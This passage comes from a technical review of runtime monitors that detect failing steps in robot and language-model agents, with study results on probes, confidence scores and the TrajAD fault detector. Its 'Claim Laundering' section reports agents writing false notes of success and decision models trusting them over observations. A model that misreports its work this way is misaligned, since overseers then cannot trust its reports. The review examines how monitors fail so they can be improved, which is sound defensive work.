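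4. Label the steps by harm. From saved states, run both the agent and the fallback several times, and label a step harmful if the fallback does better by more than the cost of switching. Doing this at every tenth step after the fault in 20 LunarLander runs, with ten repetitions for each policy, would take about 13,200 simulations per fault.
5. Set every detector's threshold to the same false-alarm rate per run, using only the calibration runs. Check the rate on the unused normal runs.
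6. Run the complete system, with its fallback, on the held-out faults and on normal runs. For each fault type, report the AUROC for harmful steps at matched times, the share of preventable failures caught in time, the alarms on harmless changes, the missed faults, the protected share of return and the slowest decision.
7. Run the same test with a random score, a step counter, a rule that never raises an alarm and a rule that always uses the fallback. A detector that can't beat these has no practical value, however high its AUROC.

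The normal runs should include enough of the agent's ordinary mistakes to test whether the signal detects those too. A test with only artificial faults would miss cases like Hodge and colleagues' example of a familiar traffic sign that a model failed to learn.

Twenty runs per fault can reveal large differences but cannot show that a detector is reliable. Even if a detector catches the fault in all 20 runs, its true miss rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Testers should calculate this uncertainty from whole runs, not single steps.

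Developers should use the held-out faults only once. If they adjust the detector after seeing the results, those faults become part of its development and the next test needs new ones. Preferably, someone who did not build the detector should choose the faults. Haider and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, an unknown fault becomes a known one as soon as a tester defines it, so even a careful test covers only faults that somebody thought of.

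## Applying the rule to language-model agents

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program carries out the commands it writes and adds the results to its input. Suppose a company asks such an agent to fix a date function that fails in leap years. The agent opens files, edits one, runs the tests and reports that the job is done.

The formal problem is the same as for the delivery robot. The history h_t is the agent's context, which contains the instructions, the tool results so far, and the agent's earlier actions and notes. The next action is either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to run. The reliability rule has to label the action before the surrounding program carries it out.

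Most research on these agents uses the failure definition. *Dream2Discern* (2026), for example, defines the task as predicting, from the history up to step t, whether a group of cooperating agents will fail. This is Agia's problem with text instead of camera images, and it again treats a wrong command as harmless if the agent later corrects it. Some systems judge single actions instead. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) mentions one, InferAct, which checks actions before they run for conflicts with the user's intent.

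A text history often contains evidence that something has gone wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a close reading of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the history contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. So in about 63% of the runs, a rule could have used evidence that no agent acted on. However, the readers knew that every run had failed, which makes such evidence easier to spot than it would be at run time.

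### Training data out of reach

Rotman and colleagues assumed access to the agent's training data. Large language models train on trillions of words, and their developers often don't disclose which ones. A model typically learns first from general text, then from examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement learning on tasks with a reward. A shell command may be common in the general text but absent from the reinforcement-learning tasks, so whether it is "unlikely under the training distribution" depends on the stage. The runs from the last stage are the closest equivalent of the robot's final rollouts, but usually only the developer has them.

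Almost every long history is new. If each tool result has a 50% chance of matching one that followed the same history in training, the chance that a whole 20-step history matches is about one in a million. A rule that flagged every new history would therefore flag nearly everything. The rule needs a measure of similarity that ignores a changed file name but not a missing minus sign, and nobody can derive such a measure from the training data.

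The developer may have the training data, the weights and the logs of earlier runs. A company that uses the model through a hosted service receives its text and perhaps the probabilities of its tokens, the short pieces of text that the model outputs one at a time. A company that can download the weights can also read the activations, but it usually doesn't get the training data.

Fully open models are the exception. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data and code for its OLMo models as well as the weights. Researchers can count how often a command occurs in the data, compare versions of the model from different points in training and, with enough computing power, retrain it. The institute's OLMoTrace tool finds passages in the training text that match a model's output word for word.

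A match between an action and a passage in the training text does not establish that the agent is competent. The command `git reset --hard` appears in many programming tutorials, but it will delete uncommitted work if the agent runs it at the wrong moment. The match covers only the action, while the action's reliability also depends on the history before it. The matching passage may also be a bad answer on a forum. Conversely, the correct fix for a private program may match nothing, and behaviour learned from rewards may have no source text.

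### Substitutes for the training data

| Substitute | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded successful runs | Logs of this agent on similar tasks | A new model or tool changes what is normal |
| Token probabilities | A service that returns them | They depend on wording as well as correctness |
| Stated confidence | A request for a number at each step | It may be informative only at the end |
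| Agreement among repeated samples | Several times the computation | All samples can share a mistake |
| Probes on activations | The weights and labelled runs | They may learn which tasks are hard |
| A trained verifier | Histories with labelled faults | It may miss other kinds of fault |

Token probabilities raise the same problem as the example of the robot at the bollard. The commands `ls -la` and `ls -al` do the same thing, so a model that gives each a probability of 0.5 is uncertain only about the order of the flags. Comparing repeated samples by what they do avoids this problem, but it doesn't detect mistakes that the samples share. Repeating whole runs is also unsuitable if each run sends an email.

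In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared several of these signals on questions that require long research, mostly on the web. They tested five models, with eight runs per question, and asked each for a confidence score from 0 to 100 at every step. The score at the last step separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the run, no signal exceeded 0.60, and even 90% of the way through, all were below 0.70. Combining the signals didn't help.

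Li and colleagues attribute this to changes of direction. On one benchmark, 87% of runs contained at least one, with an average of 8.5 per run, so an early score often applied to a line of search that the agent later dropped. They recommend using the final score to decide whether to start again. That suits a research question, where a wrong answer can be thrown away, but comes too late for an agent that has already deleted a file. Their halfway point is also known only after a run ends, so a real monitor could not use it.

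Agreement among eight complete runs did worse than the final confidence score on both web-browsing benchmarks. On a set of difficult exam questions it did slightly better, with a best AUROC of 0.78 against the confidence score's 0.76 for one model, and 0.82 against 0.74 for another.

Probes do better than token probabilities in Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*. Three fairly small models, with about 7 to 14 billion parameters, worked on tasks in the Bash command line, SQL databases and Python, with up to ten turns per task. The averages below cover the nine combinations of model and task type:

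| Signal | Average AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Overall token probability | 0.55 | 0.45–0.70 |
| Statistics of token probabilities over the run | 0.70 | 0.58–0.80 |
| Movement of the internal state between steps | 0.70 | 0.62–0.79 |
| Probe on activations at the agent's actions | 0.76 | 0.65–0.84 |

The probe averages the activations at the end of each action and predicts success from that average. It was the best signal in eight of the nine combinations. The study's other new method, which tracks how the internal state moves, did no better on average than the observable statistics. All of these scores come from complete runs, so they don't show how early a warning would come.

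A monitor can be built from recorded successful runs, without examples of failure. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) trained small networks to predict numerical features of an agent's next step, such as a summary of its text and the type of action. The monitor adds up the prediction errors in a CUSUM. When calibrated on one language model and used on another, it had an AUROC of 0.527 and flagged 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the second model raised the AUROC to 0.885.

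Those tests used failures that Dubey had injected. On natural failures, monitors without recalibration ranked runs no better than chance. On a public dataset of other agents' runs, the AUROC was a respectable 0.745, but with a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, the monitor caught only 4.8% of failures, about as many as random alarms at that rate would have caught.

A simple calculation outperformed the monitor where the task allowed it. Dubey used the tool results that agents had received to recompute the totals they reported. This caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and flagged 17% of healthy runs. Also checking that the agent had made every required call raised detection to 96%. For the date function, the equivalent is to run tests that the agent can't edit.

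### Hard tasks and failing runs

A failure predictor can score well by recognising hard tasks, just as a robot's probe can score well by telling plates from cups. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in large collections of repeated attempts at the same tasks. In one collection of 80,036 programming runs by three models, a predictor that used only each model's failure rate on each task had an AUROC of 0.945 overall but 0.5, or chance level, within a task. Predictors that used the run itself had a within-task AUROC of 0.517 after two turns, 0.543 after five and 0.653 after twenty. In another collection, from a single stronger model, these predictors stayed at about 0.50 throughout. Probes on activations averaged 0.51 in early turns. A weak early signal is still possible, because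 one of the two probe tests could not reliably detect an AUROC below about 0.55.

The failures of weaker models were easier to predict. Across 17 models, within-task AUROC fell as capability rose, from 0.832 for the weakest to 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. If this pattern holds, monitors will perform worse on the strongest agents than in tests on small models.

*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports much better early predictions, using linear probes trained on three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters in a crafting game and a simulated web shop. For one model in the game, the probe had an AUROC of 0.86 after the first round. The system checks a run at each of the first six rounds and stops it if failure looks likely. With thresholds meant to let 90% of successful runs finish, it saved between 25% and 60% of the generated tokens.

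The probes faced tasks that were not in their training data, but in the same two environments. Ruan and colleagues did not test transfer to a new environment without recalibration. Their AUROCs also compare runs of different tasks, so some of the early signal may be task difficulty. They had four or eight attempts at each task and could check this with the data they already have. (The same question can't be settled for Mammen and colleagues' probe, because each model made only one run per task.)

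Recognising hopeless tasks can still save computation. In replays of recorded runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that choosing which tasks to attempt led to far more solved tasks than stopping runs early. Adding an early-stopping monitor helped only if its within-task AUROC reached 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million.

Those thresholds apply when a failed run wastes only tokens. If the agent can delete customer records, a missed failure does far more harm than a pause for approval, so a weaker signal may justify the pause. But a signal at 0.50 cannot help choose which attempt to pause, however harmful a missed failure would be.

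### TrajAD

Developers who lack labelled failures can make their own. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, started from successful runs in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web navigation and simulated household tasks. For each run they created a faulty twin:

1. Choose a step, usually somewhere in the middle.
2. Insert a fault there, such as a flawed line of reasoning, a wrong tool, a pointless loop, or a signal that the task is finished which the agent then ignores.
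3. Have a strong language model write the rest of the run so that it follows from the fault.

The position of the fault is known, so no one has to label it by hand. The resulting dataset has 63,484 runs, half of them faulty. Human reviewers checked 500 samples and agreed with the recorded type of fault in 96.2% of cases and with its position in 94.5%. Liu and colleagues then trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to decide whether a run is faulty and to identify the first bad step. An agent could then go back to just before that step and try again.

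| Test | Model | Detection (macro-F1) | Fault correctly located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of task | Same model without the training | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| Familiar kinds of task | TrajAD | 81.8% | 53.8% |
| Household tasks | Same model without the training | 70.9% | 11.5% |
| Household tasks | TrajAD trained on the other four areas | 83.1% | 38.3% |
| Household tasks | TrajAD trained on all five areas | 83.8% | 52.5% |

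Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for normal and faulty runs. Fault detection transferred almost completely to household tasks, but locating the fault transferred only partly. A fault counted as located only if the model gave the right step number and a description that roughly matched the real one. Without the description requirement, models could score about 71.5% by guessing the step.

The transfer result is encouraging, but the same procedure produced all the training and test faults, including those in the held-out household tasks. In a faulty run, a language model wrote everything after the inserted error, whereas normal runs were left unchanged. A verifier could therefore score well, even on the held-out tasks, by recognising a change in writing style. A fairer test would use natural failures, or normal runs in which the same language model had rewritten the second half without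 adding a fault.

The verifier also looks better than it would in use because the dataset has equal numbers of normal and faulty runs. If it misjudges 18% of each, which is about TrajAD's overall error rate, and only 5% of the runs it checks are faulty, about one alarm in five will be correct. Some of those correct alarms will be for runs that succeed anyway, because the dataset counts wasted steps as faults.

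### Claim Laundering

An agent's context contains its own notes about what it did, and these can be wrong. For example, the agent may note that a tap on a phone screen was "successfully completed" when the tap missed its target. *Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when such a note conflicts with the latest observation.

The study examined decision models, small, fast models that choose an agent's next action from a list of options. It tested them on real phone screens, a text-based household game called ALFWorld, and a simulated web shop. In each case, the agent had just taken a step that should have completed the task or an important part of it. The decision model then had to choose whether to commit by declaring the phone task complete, moving on in the game, or buying the product.

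Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues made five versions of each of 1,235 such situations:

| Version | Action in the record | Claim of success in the record | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done | Yes | No | The step worked |
| Done, with claim | Yes | Yes | The step worked |
| Honest | No | No | Nothing has changed |
| Logged | Yes | No | Nothing has changed |
| Logged, with claim | Yes | Yes | Nothing has changed |

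Comparing "done" with "logged" isolates the effect of the observation, and comparing "logged" with "honest" isolates the effect of the recorded action. Adding the claim to "logged" isolates the effect of the claim. Each effect is the average change in the log probability of committing.

In all 12 configurations (four models in three settings), the recorded action or the claim had a larger effect than the observation. In the phone setting, recording the action made Jev, a commercial model, about 10 times as likely to declare the task complete, while a screen on which the step had worked made it 1.8 times as likely. The gap was smallest for Kev-4B in the household game, where the claim had an effect of 0.32 and the observation 0.28.

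After a failed step with a false claim of success, the models committed in 53–100% of cases:

| Model | Phones | Household game | Web shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| decider-4b | 95% | 90% | 100% |
| Kev-4B | 96% | 80% | 53% |
| decider-12b | 84% | 97% | 99% |
| Jev | 88% | 95% | 99% |

The comparison of effects is somewhat biased towards the record, because the observation changes only after the action is in the record, when the probability of committing may already be close to 1. If recording the action raises that probability from 0.10 to 0.98, even perfect evidence of success can multiply it by no more than 1.02. The error rates in the table are stronger evidence and don't depend on this comparison.

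The false claims in these tests were templates, but language models write similar ones. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave a model with 9 billion parameters the screens from before and after 200 phone actions that had no effect, and had it summarise each action. It reported success for 39% of them. Given those false summaries, three decision models declared the task complete in 77%, 94% and 80% of cases, compared with 26%, 48% and 27% when given accurate summaries.

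The models' activations often contained the information needed to avoid the error. On phone cases that all contained a claim of success, the three open models' outputs distinguished working steps from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.51–0.61. Linear probes on the models' activations reached 0.74–0.79 on apps excluded from the probes' training data. In the other two settings the probes reached 1.00, but so did a classifier that used only the input text, because failures there leave a fixed phrase or an unselected option.

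To find where this information loses its influence, the researchers copied activations from one version of a case into another, one layer at a time. In decider-4b, which has 32 layers, copying layer 24 transferred 60% of the observation's effect on phones but only 25% of the claim's. Copying layer 30 transferred 62% of the claim's effect. The claim therefore gains most of its influence in the last layers, after the observation has reached the point where the model forms its answer.

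Their detector, EVIGATE, is a probe on a middle layer. When the model chooses to commit and the probe gives a low probability that the last step worked, EVIGATE blocks the choice and the agent takes its best alternative. It needs labelled examples to set its weights and threshold. In live tests with decider-4b, the researchers made actions fail silently, 30% of the time in the game and shop and 40% of first attempts in a phone simulator. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

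| Condition | Phone simulator | Household game | Web shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 77.2 | 42.5 | 8.5 |
| Asking the model whether the step worked | 83.2 | 61.2 | 7.0 |
| EVIGATE fitted to the offline cases | Not tested | 58.2 | 2.5 |
| EVIGATE fitted to states from the target setting | 82.4 | 61.2 | 13.5 |
| Blocking at random, about as often | 77.6 | 58.2 | 4.5 |

The detector separated good and bad purchases almost perfectly offline. In the live web shop, without refitting, it blocked 95% of purchases, and the agent completed fewer tasks than with no detector. In the household game it did no better than random blocking. The live histories differed from the offline ones in having a written thought at every step and other sequences of pages. Refitting took 148 labelled states from the live agent in the game and 480 in the shop.

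Even the refitted detector had no clear advantage over random blocking in the household game (a difference of 3 points, 95% interval −1.5 to 7.5). Most of the steps it checked had failed, so trying again was nearly always right. In the shop, blocking had to be selective. With blocking, the agent made 46 purchases instead of 78 but completed 27 tasks instead of 17. After a blocked purchase, it often wandered instead of selecting the missing option, so a better fallback might have helped more than a better detector.

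Removing the record is a poor remedy because the record also contains the agent's progress. Without it, decider-4b rejected 93% of correct completions on phones. Training the model on paired phone cases cut its wrong completions from 91% to 47% on new apps, but left its errors in the game and the shop unchanged. Training on enough cases from all three settings reduced errors in all of them.

These experiments tested small decision models with artificially frequent failures, so they don't establish how often the problem occurs in ordinary use, or whether large models that write out their reasoning have it to the same degree. They do show that the options for detecting and correcting these errors depend heavily on access to the model. Jev made the same errors, but its users cannot probe its activations or retrain it. They can ask it in a second question whether the step worked, which in the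 offline tests gave a balanced accuracy of 0.99 in the household game but only 0.69 on phones and 0.76 in the shop.
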